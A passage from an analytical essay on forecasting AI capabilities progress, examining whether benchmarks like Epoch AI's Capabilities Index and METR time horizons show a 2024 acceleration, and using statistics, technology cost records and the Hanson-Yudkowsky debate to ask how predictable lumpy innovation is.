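Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used that extended version to look for a bend. The analysts tried thousands of possible dates, fitting one line before each date and another after it. The errors were smallest with a break at 8 April 2024, where the slope nearly doubled from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Two lines predicted the data better than one in about 80 to 90 percent of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra parameters.

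The estimated date of the bend is five months before o1-preview, but this may not rule out reasoning training as the cause. The method required the two lines to meet, so it could find a bend but not a jump. If capability had both a jump and a bend in September 2024, this kind of fit would tend to place the bend too early. The two lines from Epoch AI's later analysis, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024.

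The data may also have made the break appear earlier than it was. The older table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3, dated May 2024. The newer table lists two versions of that model, one from May with 127.2 and one from September with 132.7, so the older analysis probably counted a September result as a May one. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

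Still, non-reasoning models had begun to improve faster before o1. The best score among them rose only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then 11.1 points between February 2024 and February 2025, including more than 3 points before any reasoning model was on the market. The non-reasoning slope of 6 points a year averages a nearly flat year and a fast one, so it understates how quickly these models were improving when reasoning models appeared.

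The flat year also affects how unusual the later pace looks. In the extended version, the record rose by about 17 points in the 15 months before GPT-4, or 13 a year. Scores from that period are very uncertain, but they are also consistent with GPT-4 being a jump, after which other developers spent a year catching up and progress returned to roughly its earlier pace. In that case, the bend would be much smaller than 90 percent.

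### One trend against two

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more demanding test because it judged curves by how well they predicted later results. It compared eight descriptions of progress, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that steepen gradually. The analysts fitted each one to the earliest data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

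They did this for the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and two indexes of their own, one built from mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Separate lines fit best on all but the WeirdML index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others, so the data suggest both a jump and a bend. However, several of the gradually steepening curves fit almost as well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

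A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. That could explain why no acceleration appeared. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed an acceleration.

Separate lines work well in hindsight, but they would have been little help to a forecaster in mid-2024, because the reasoning line had no points yet. It had almost none for several months after o1-preview. During those months, a forecaster could have seen that the record had jumped, but not whether progress would then be faster, slower or unchanged.

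### Task length as a measure of capability

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, uses a different scale. Its time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe its pace by the time it takes to double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, in days:

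| Period | Old set of tasks | New set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The 196-day figure in the second column uses old results for pre-2023 models. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

Extrapolating the older trend can produce forecasts that are much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra recalls that the longest measured horizon was about five hours when she made her predictions for 2026. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, while a year of growth from the same starting point at the pace since 2024 would lead to about 85 hours. A month after making her predictions, she felt that those for software engineering were "much too conservative".

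More recent estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, reports METR's updated figure of 123 days for 2023 onwards, as of 20 February 2026, and an estimate of 100 days since 2024. Ho and colleagues, in their 2025 work on combining benchmarks, converted the Capabilities Index into time horizons and found a doubling time of four to five months. They used METR's results to fit the conversion, so this evidence is only partly independent.

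The size of the bend depends on which tasks METR includes. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks, and 89 times as long on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend.

The newest values are the least reliable. Only 31 tasks in the new set take a person eight hours or longer, and METR timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes therefore has an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, down from 14.5 before METR corrected its method in March 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR regards values above 16 hours as less reliable because its tasks can hardly distinguish between models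 at that level. The series can no longer show clearly whether the pace has changed again.

Hours are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so a modest improvement then could have looked like a jump.

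METR's published trend seems to avoid most of this problem by accident. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's underlying ability and rescaled it, the results nearly matched METR's horizons. METR's plot may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth it shows.

### Two S-curves instead of one exponential

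A new technology often improves quickly at first and then levels off, following an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's exponential may consist of two such curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning capability each follow an S-curve over release date, with reasoning set to zero for models without it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the two parts are multiplied, reasoning can keep total capability growing after base capability levels off. In the fit to 15 frontier models, base capability grew fastest in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to grow fastest in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattens unless there is another breakthrough.

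This model has an average squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The difference is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the same data they used for fitting, and their model has more adjustable parameters. They also measured errors in minutes, so a few AI models with long time horizons dominate the result, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present their model as a plausible alternative, not as a forecast.

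A simpler version of their argument, which fitted one S-curve to the whole series, failed quickly. That curve had the lowest error of all, at 27, and its growth was fastest in June 2025. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height when it is growing fastest. Horizons were then around 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be a little over three hours. Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared.

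That failure doesn't refute the two-curve version, which predicts a plateau only after mid-2026. By then, METR's tasks had become too easy to detect one. METR had warned about fits of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The early part of an S-curve looks very similar to an exponential, so without evidence of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". Whether the trend is an S-curve or an exponential depends on whether new breakthroughs keep arriving, which the fit can't show.

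### Why a single benchmark jumps more than an index

Single benchmarks often show much more sudden progress than any of these series. The Capabilities Index rests on an assumption by Ho and colleagues that explains why:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the questions are similar in difficulty. This is another sigmoid, steepest where C equals D, so steady growth in capability looks like stagnation, then a breakthrough, then saturation.

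Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 nano, at 138.8 on the index, solved 8 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini, in one of its settings, was at 142.0 and solved 19 percent. The score more than doubled over 3.2 index points, and the record rises by that much in less than three months. If the same curve holds at higher scores, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 14 index points, or one year of ordinary progress.

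A real jump can also look large or negligible depending on the model's starting score on the benchmark. With the same curve, a jump of 4.7 index points could raise a score from 32 to 68 percent, but it would raise a score of 1 percent to only about 4 percent.

An index reduces these distortions because it combines benchmarks at different stages, some nearly saturated and others where progress has barely started. But it also averages out gains that occur only on certain tasks, so it can hide a real breakthrough.

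### What changed in 2024?

The idea of training models to reason is the most natural explanation for the jump in late 2024, because the timing fits and o1 led by an unusual margin. The idea explains the faster growth afterwards less well, because a one-time gain would raise capability without changing its growth rate. For growth to stay faster, developers had to keep getting more out of the method.

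They could do so at first by spending more compute on reinforcement learning. In notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 used about 10 percent as much compute as pre-training. For xAI's Grok 4, it assumes a share between 10 and 100 percent. While the share is small, reinforcement learning compute can grow much faster than total compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a developer can increase it 100-fold while only doubling the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, which takes more than a year if compute budgets grow fourfold a year.

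This explanation implies that the faster pace is temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Growth in the Capabilities Index had not slowed by June 2026, when the record score was still slightly above the trend line. That is mild evidence against an early slowdown, but developers may have found other sources of improvement.

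Neither reasoning training nor the compute spent on it explains why ordinary models improved so quickly in the first half of 2024. Better training data could, and it would fit the evidence from smaller models that data contributes more than model design. But developers publish little about their data, so the main support for this explanation is that the others are incomplete.

The change could also come partly from the choice of tests. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, tasks with checkable answers that developers have deliberately trained their models to do. *General capability* objects more broadly that benchmarks are "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that people design and select tests with existing models' abilities in mind.

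The same essay points out that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of the index. A rise from 120 to 130 need not represent the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. If the scale were stretched at the lower end, progress before 2024 would look faster and some of the bend would disappear. A jump depends less on the scale, since two models released close together with very different scores remain far apart on any reasonable scale.

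### Signs of another bend

A few later results suggest that the pace may have changed again, but only on particular measures. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' judgement about research experiments with that of human experts. Its trend changed in December 2025, at GPT-5.2, both over time and relative to the Capabilities Index. The index itself rose by about 15 points a year both before and after that date. *TasteVal*'s method selects the date that best separates the data, so it would produce a date even if progress had been steady.

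According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models, so outsiders cannot reproduce it from public scores.

Even a breakthrough as large as the one in 2024 could be hard to recognise. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models projects a record of 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.3. Another jump of 4.7 points would bring the record to 174.6, still inside the interval.

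## When do separate inventions add up to a steady rate?

The jump in the Capabilities Index in late 2024 equaled four or five months of ordinary progress, so it alone would not have made a forecast far wrong. Larger jumps would cause larger errors. The reliability of a yearly rate depends on how many innovations fall within the forecast period and how unequal they are.

Gains from separate innovations add up on a logarithmic scale. If n innovations are independent and of similar size, their sum grows in proportion to n, but its random spread grows only in proportion to √n, because above-average and below-average gains partly cancel. The spread is about 10 percent of the total with 100 innovations and about 1 percent with 10,000. With many innovations, the total is therefore close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

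### Two fields that both average threefold a year

Suppose innovations in two imaginary fields arrive at random, independently of one another, and at a constant average rate within each field. This is a Poisson process, so the number of arrivals in any period has a variance equal to its mean. In the small-step field, an average of 20 innovations arrive each year, and each multiplies efficiency by about 1.056. In the large-step field, an innovation arrives every two years on average and multiplies efficiency by 9. On a logarithmic scale, both fields average a threefold gain in efficiency per year, so the natural forecast for five years is a gain of 3^5 = 243 times.

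The standard deviation of the total, on the logarithmic scale, is the size of one step times the square root of the expected number of steps:

small steps: ln 1.056 × √100 = 0.055 × 10 = 0.55

large steps: ln 9 × √2.5 = 2.20 × 1.58 = 3.47

As factors, these are e^0.55 ≈ 1.7 and e^3.47 ≈ 32. An error of one standard deviation puts the small-step field at about 140 or 420 instead of 243, and the large-step field at about 8 or 7,800. Because large steps come in whole numbers, the possible outcomes in that field are easy to list:

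| Large innovations in five years | Probability | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1 |
| 1 | 21% | 9 |
| 2 | 26% | 81 |
| 3 | 21% | 729 |
| 4 | 13% | 6,561 |
| 5 or more | 11% | 59,049 or more |

The total is within a factor of three of the forecast in 47 percent of cases, compared with about 96 percent in the small-step field.

The errors are smaller when measured in time, because compute also grows. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, a 32-fold shortfall delays a given level by about 1.4 years, and a 1.7-fold shortfall delays it by less than three months.

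A forecaster also has to estimate the average rate from past data. In the large-step field, ten years contain only five innovations on average, give or take 2.2, so the measured rate typically falls between 1.8-fold and 4.9-fold a year. Two analysts using data from different decades could forecast gains of 21-fold and 2,800-fold for the same five years. In the small-step field, ten years of data narrow the estimate to between about 2.8-fold and 3.2-fold a year.

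Published error bars don't account for this kind of luck. The interval of 1.8 to 6.3 from Ho and colleagues reflects how precisely they could estimate past growth from their data. Even a perfect measurement of that growth would not show whether the period had unusually many large innovations.

The forecast level becomes less accurate over a longer period. When the period goes from five years to ten, the typical error rises from 1.7 to 2.2 in the small-step field and from 32 to 136 in the large-step field. But the estimate of the average yearly rate improves, because the error grows more slowly than the total.

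### Unequal sizes and inventions that come in families

Real fields have innovations of many sizes, and the largest cause most of the uncertainty because each innovation contributes to the variance in proportion to the square of its logarithm. Suppose efficiency triples each year on average, with half of that progress coming from small steps and half from tenfold innovations, which then arrive about once every four years. A five-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of 13, and the small steps would account for only about 2 percent of the variance. A field can therefore be hard to forecast even if a laboratory in it finds small improvements every week. Amodei's multipliers, which range from 1.2 to an occasional 10, are compatible with this mixture.

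Averaging works even less well if the logarithms of the gains are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large values are much more common than in a bell curve. Halving the relative error normally takes four times as many innovations. If the logarithms follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, it takes eight times as many, and a single innovation can outweigh years of others. If instead the gains themselves follow a power law, their logarithms are only exponentially distributed. This doubles the variance compared with equal steps at the same rate, but four times as many innovations still halve the relative error.

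Dependence between inventions can make progress as unpredictable as large steps do. Suppose the innovations in the small-step field come in families of 20, each made possible by a single discovery, with one family arriving in an average year. Each innovation still multiplies efficiency by only 1.056, but the typical error over five years rises from a factor of 1.7 to about 12, because each family has the effect of a single threefold step. An analyst who counted innovations and measured each separately would think progress was far more predictable than it was. The many refinements of the Transformer may be a family of this kind, since most of them would not exist without it.

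Some forms of dependence between innovations make progress steadier. If two innovations solve the same problem, whichever comes second adds little, so it matters less which one the field finds. The ablation experiments, in which gains measured separately did not multiply, suggest that such overlap is common. A stalled field may also attract more effort, which would also steady progress. The averaging argument therefore isn't enough to determine how steady AI progress should be. The best available guide outside AI is how similar trends have behaved in other technologies.

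### How wrong have trend forecasts been elsewhere?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts on cost records. They began with 66 technologies, from beer and polystyrene to transistors and DNA sequencing, chosen mainly because data existed, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past date, they extended the trend of the preceding five years and compared the result with what followed. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years.

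Their model treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a trend:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks have a standard deviation of K. Shocks accumulate, so a year without progress leaves costs permanently higher than the old trend predicted. Under an ordinary trend line, costs would instead return to the line after each deviation. The random walk better describes a field that depends on inventions, because a year without an invention isn't necessarily followed by faster progress.

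If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets is the accumulation of future shocks, and the second is the error from estimating the trend on limited data. When K also has to be estimated from the same m changes, the whole expression is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3). Without that correction, ten years of data and a five-year forecast give 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, compared with 5 if the trend were known. In the imaginary fields, this raises the typical error from 1.7 to 2.0 for small steps and from 32 to about 70 for large ones.

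The estimates of K from Farmer and Lafond allow a direct comparison. The last column below gives the typical five-year error if the forecaster already knows the trend:

| Technology | Yearly improvement | K | Five-year error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 1.1-fold | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| Transistors | 1.6-fold | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 1.6-fold | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| Hard disks | 1.8-fold | 0.32 | 2.0 |
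| DNA sequencing | 2.3-fold | 0.83 | 6.4 |
| Small-step field | 3-fold | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Large-step field | 3-fold | 1.55 | 32 |

Technologies that improve faster generally have noisier trends. Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a curve to this relation, and offer only tentative explanations for it. For a technology that improves threefold a year, the fits imply a typical five-year error of about 6.8 or 3.4, which puts it between the two imaginary fields. This extrapolates beyond their data, where the fastest-improving technology is DNA sequencing, with only 13 years of prices.

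The study offers some reassurance to people who forecast from trends. It found little evidence of heavy tails in the forecast errors, and although several cost records have clear breaks, these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. It also found that good years tend to follow good years, which makes errors grow faster than the simple formula implies.

There are two reasons to expect AI to be harder to forecast. First, Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that showed no statistically clear improvement over the whole record. This removed many cases where progress stalled, and a forecaster could not have applied the same filter in advance. Second, they measured the cost of existing products. A product's price averages over many factories that adopt new methods at different times, so it resembles the falling cost of matching an existing AI model more than the arrival of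 a new capability.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from time trends with forecasts from Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. In the great majority of cases, the two forecasts erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If AI is similar, tying algorithmic progress to research spending instead of the date would leave most of the forecast error.

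### Algorithms outside AI

Costs reflect manufacturing and input prices as well as ideas. The broadest evidence on ideas alone comes from *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021). Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if, in the worst case, its number of operations grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms.

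By that standard there were 163 improvements, or 1.44 per family after its first algorithm. Nearly half of the families showed little or no progress, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because a new algorithm cut the number of operations from exponential to polynomial. The median family improved by 15 percent a year for problems with a million items. Sherry and Thompson describe the steps as "large, but infrequent", in contrast to the smooth progress of hardware.

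One family shows how extreme this can be. The task is to find the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum:

| Date | Operations for n numbers | Gain over previous method at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | – |
| By 1979 | n² | 1,000,000 |
| By 1979 | n log n | about 50,000 |
| 1982 | n | about 20 |

Three steps in five years made the calculation a trillion times faster. No further gain of this kind has followed since 1982, and none is possible, because any method has to read the whole list. A trend line through those five years would have fitted the data closely but wrongly predicted that the gains would continue.

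Individual families look like the large-step field, with even fewer and larger steps. This is partly due to how the study defines an improvement. Making sorting twice as fast without changing how the work grows with the length of the list would not count. Sherry and Thompson also left out approximate methods, parallel versions that spread the work over many processors, and savings in memory. Training a neural network is an approximate method, and much of the recent progress in it consists of the kinds of improvement the study excludes.

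Its finding that improvement depends on problem size carries over better. For nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the stored item most similar to a given one, the measured improvement is 15-fold with 100 items and about 4 million-fold with 100 million. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is a similar but smaller effect. The size of this type of innovation depends on who uses it, so an averaging argument has to use sizes measured at the scale at which the forecaster expects developers to work.

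The rate also depends on how many families are counted. The 163 improvements since 1940 average about two a year across all the textbook problems, but a typical family has only one in several decades. A forecast about software in general can draw on that larger pool, unlike a forecast about one architecture.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined measured performance instead of theory and found much smoother progress. MIRI published the report to help people understand how quickly an AI might improve itself, and Grace listed the size of jumps and the share of progress from large insights among the relevant questions. She collected records for logic puzzles, board games, factoring, physics simulations, scheduling and related optimisation problems, and machine learning. Overall, she concluded that improvements tend to be incremental and form a relatively smooth curve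 "on the scale of years".

Her averages combine very uneven changes. One of her areas is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Programs compete to solve such problems on nearly the same hardware. For 189 practical and handcrafted problems that appeared in two successive contests, the best time fell by 35 percent on average over two years. The reductions for individual problems were spread almost evenly between zero and nearly 100 percent. Some problems took longer, a few of them up to ten times longer.

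Consistent with the averaging argument, the mean is far steadier than its parts, but it is still not very steady. The time fell by 13 percent a year between the 2007 and 2009 contests and by 36 percent a year between 2009 and 2011, more than new processors probably explain. Older records that a SAT researcher collected contain much sharper steps. Solving one problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times, followed by only an elevenfold speedup over the next five years. However, he picked his examples to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware he used.

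Chess programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Yet Grace found that virtually all of the progress after 2006 seemed to come in one jump. Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of Go's handicap system) a year for three decades. Her data end in 2013, before AlphaGo's breakthrough, and gave no sign that it was coming.

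Taken at face value, these records suggest that a broad score improves through small steps over several years, while any single task improves through a mixture of step sizes. The records look smoother than the underlying ideas probably were, for two reasons. Hardware supplied roughly half of the progress in chess and Go, and it improved steadily. Public competitions also concentrate effort on a fixed measure, as AI benchmarks do, so the records are a weaker guide to abilities that nobody is measuring yet. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, cautions that the results have not kept up with machine learning since 2013.

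### How common are large jumps?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, searched the history of technology for jumps in progress. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it added beyond the time that had actually passed. For example, if progress had been two units a year and a new record five years later was 200 units higher, that record represented 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers classed jumps of at least ten years as moderate and those of at least a hundred as large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it robust.

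*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas and reports ten events that produced large and robust jumps, including the first atomic bombs, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Such jumps appeared in 32 percent of the trends. They accounted for 14 percent of all progress, and for 38 percent of progress in the trends that had at least one.

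These frequencies are too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. Their search began with around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a separate sample of 50 technologies, judged that 12 had a big discontinuity, and assumed that about a third of those would pass the stricter test. The frequency would then be 8 percent instead of 32 percent.

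The result also depends on the curve used to represent past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve, which fits the naval data well.

For AI, the main difficulty is that the study measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Where efficiency grows threefold a year, a ten-year jump is a factor of 59,000. The ninefold innovations of the large-step field equal only two years of progress each, so they would not count even as moderate jumps, although they make five-year forecasts nearly useless. The study's two null results in AI are therefore weak evidence for steadiness. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, yet the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in an email that Grace reproduced in her 2013 report, described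 the field as stunned by an error rate of 15 percent when everyone else had 25 percent.

The other null result is chess, where the largest departure was a rating in 2008 about four years ahead of the trend. That lead may be mostly an artefact, because the association that compiled the ratings moved to faster computers that year. Grace says the change raised ratings by 120 points on average, or more than two years of progress at the usual pace.

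The pattern of where jumps happen carries over better. Grace describes aeroplanes that became faster year by year without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly far enough. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, all the earlier gains in speed counted at once. Anyone tracking aircraft speed and range separately might have seen the jump coming. A language model that becomes steadily more reliable may likewise fail at every long task until it makes few enough mistakes to finish one.

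Sharp changes in growth rate also tended to coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. For example, after the discovery of a new class of superconductors, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. It fits the AI record of 2024, which has both a jump and a change in growth rate, but it conflicts with the assumption in the two imaginary fields that a large innovation leaves the later rate unchanged.

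### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpy innovation

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued over these questions in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Their immediate subject was whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Much of their disagreement was about how lumpy innovation is.

Hanson argued from economic history that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, often made by people adapting a technology to their own needs, and that famous inventions usually achieve little until such improvements accumulate. He expected AI to be similar, with ability depending on a large stock of tools and knowledge that no team could build alone. A lucky discovery would give its owner only a modest lead, because teams copy and trade with one another. In his view, anyone who expects AI to be an exception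 should explain what makes it different from other fields.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence was the exception. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. A modest number of design changes therefore seems to have produced an enormous increase in ability. He expected AI to depend similarly on a few deep insights. He also expected progress to feed on itself, because a system that improves its own design can use each improvement to find the next, much as a nuclear chain reaction grows once each fission triggers more than one other.

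Hanson traced the human advantage largely to culture. Once people could pass on what they had learned, small innovations accumulated over generations, so the sudden difference does not require a sudden improvement in the individual brain. Another answer to Yudkowsky is that natural selection did not act directly on engineering ability. Grace found more jumps in secondary features of a product than in measures of its main purpose, which suggests that neglected qualities are more likely to improve suddenly. Thousands of researchers now work directly on the abilities of AI systems, so a single neglected change is less likely to have such a large effect.

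Of the two imaginary fields, Hanson describes the one with small steps and Yudkowsky the one with large steps, though Yudkowsky adds that innovations arrive faster as they accumulate. The evidence from language models differs by period. Experiments attribute most of the measured gain up to 2023 to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which favours Yudkowsky on the size of steps. The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 seems to have come from many ordinary improvements, which favours Hanson. Neither result tests Yudkowsky's claim that innovations arrive faster as they accumulate.

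Hanson's point about copying concerns how gains are shared among companies, not whether the field improves at a steady yearly rate. Google published the Transformer, and competitors caught up with o1 in a little over three months, so neither innovation gave one company a lasting lead. But a ninefold gain that everybody shares within months is still a ninefold step for the field, and sharing it doesn't make the field's total progress any easier to forecast.

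Hanson has also suggested why the total might be regular. Grace's 2013 report found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware in most of the areas she studied, a coincidence that needs explaining if the two are unrelated. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he proposes that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which are hard to explore without better computers. Each generation of hardware would then let researchers test more of them. Because computing power would limit progress more than the supply of ideas, successful ideas would arrive at a rate that follows its smooth growth.

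This can be tested. Single processors are no longer getting faster as quickly as they did, but the number working in parallel keeps growing. If the idea is right, methods that run in parallel should keep improving as quickly as before, and strictly sequential ones should improve more slowly. Sherry and Thompson left out parallel versions of algorithms, so their data can't be used for this test.

For AI, Hanson's explanation would link algorithmic progress to the compute available for experiments. Scale-dependent innovations create a separate link, to the compute used in the largest training runs. Under Hanson's explanation, the average arrival rate would be more dependable as long as experimental compute kept growing at its usual pace. But the steps would be no smaller, and the large-step field already had a perfectly constant arrival rate.

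## Could the past breakthroughs have been foreseen?

If the arrival rate were constant, a forecaster could estimate roughly how many large innovations to expect in a decade, but not what they would be. Critics of the yearly rate often say that nobody could have foreseen attention, RLHF or reasoning training. Whether that is true depends on which of four things the forecaster is predicting: the idea itself, the date it takes wide effect, the size of its gain, or the total gain from all innovations over a period. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about the others.

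### From publication to effect

All four of the innovations that critics name were in print before they changed what most people could do with AI:

| Idea | In print | Wide effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | Transformer, June 2017 | 2 years 9 months |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Instruction tuning | September 2021 | general use during 2022 | about 1 year |
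| Chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step) | January 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 2 years 8 months |

The choice of end points is partly arbitrary. Attention's interval grows by about a year if it ends in 2018, when the Transformer came into wide use, and RLHF's interval shrinks by ten months if it ends with InstructGPT. Either way, a well-read forecaster in 2018 could have named both attention and learning from human preferences, because both ideas already existed.

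Picking the successful ideas out of the literature was much harder. The table contains only ideas that succeeded, because an idea that never had an effect has no interval. Suppose three of 100 promising ideas become important. Someone who knows exactly how long successful ideas take, but picks one of the 100 at random, still has only a 3 percent chance of picking an important one.

The leading methods of the time were not a reliable guide to later breakthroughs either. The Netflix Prize was a million-dollar contest to predict people's film ratings. Yudkowsky recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the winning submission of 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. None of those families used the modern approach of training one large network for a long time.

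In the same essay, Yudkowsky underestimated mixture-of-experts. He used it as an example of a technique that might mature, but wrote that it was not his "mainline prediction" that it would go anywhere. Leading developers now use it widely. He added that he would not have drawn attention to the method if he had thought it promising, because he did not want to speed AI up. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about promising methods, so the public record probably leaves out some of the best-informed predictions.

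### What people predicted

The most impressive prediction concerns reasoning. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner used the word "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He counted RLHF, chain-of-thought prompting and tools as past examples, and suggested that test-time compute could be the next large one. He wrote that models could do only a few minutes' worth of thinking on a problem, and that a fairly small amount of further training might teach them to plan, catch their own errors and keep going for far longer. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later.

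Aschenbrenner also roughly estimated that, if the pattern from board games held, 10,000 times more test-time compute might help as much as 1,000 times more pre-training, or three orders of magnitude for every four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, produced roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as its predecessor. At Aschenbrenner's ratio, that would be equivalent to 9 to 22 times more pre-training, a range that includes the central estimate of about 10 for reasoning training. The match may be luck, since the measured gains ranged from 1 to 100. Aschenbrenner had also worked at OpenAI until that spring, so his essay is better evidence that people close to the work could foresee the idea than that outsiders could.

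Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. His year-by-year scenario included popular chatbots, enormous hype, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and programs that chain together many calls to a language model. Later in the scenario, developers use reinforcement learning to train large pre-trained models further so that they can act as agents. The broad ideas hold up well, but at least one date was too late. He had AI matching expert players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

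People remember these two documents because they did well, so a fairer test is to use forecasts collected before the results were known. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but the actual result was 50.3 percent.

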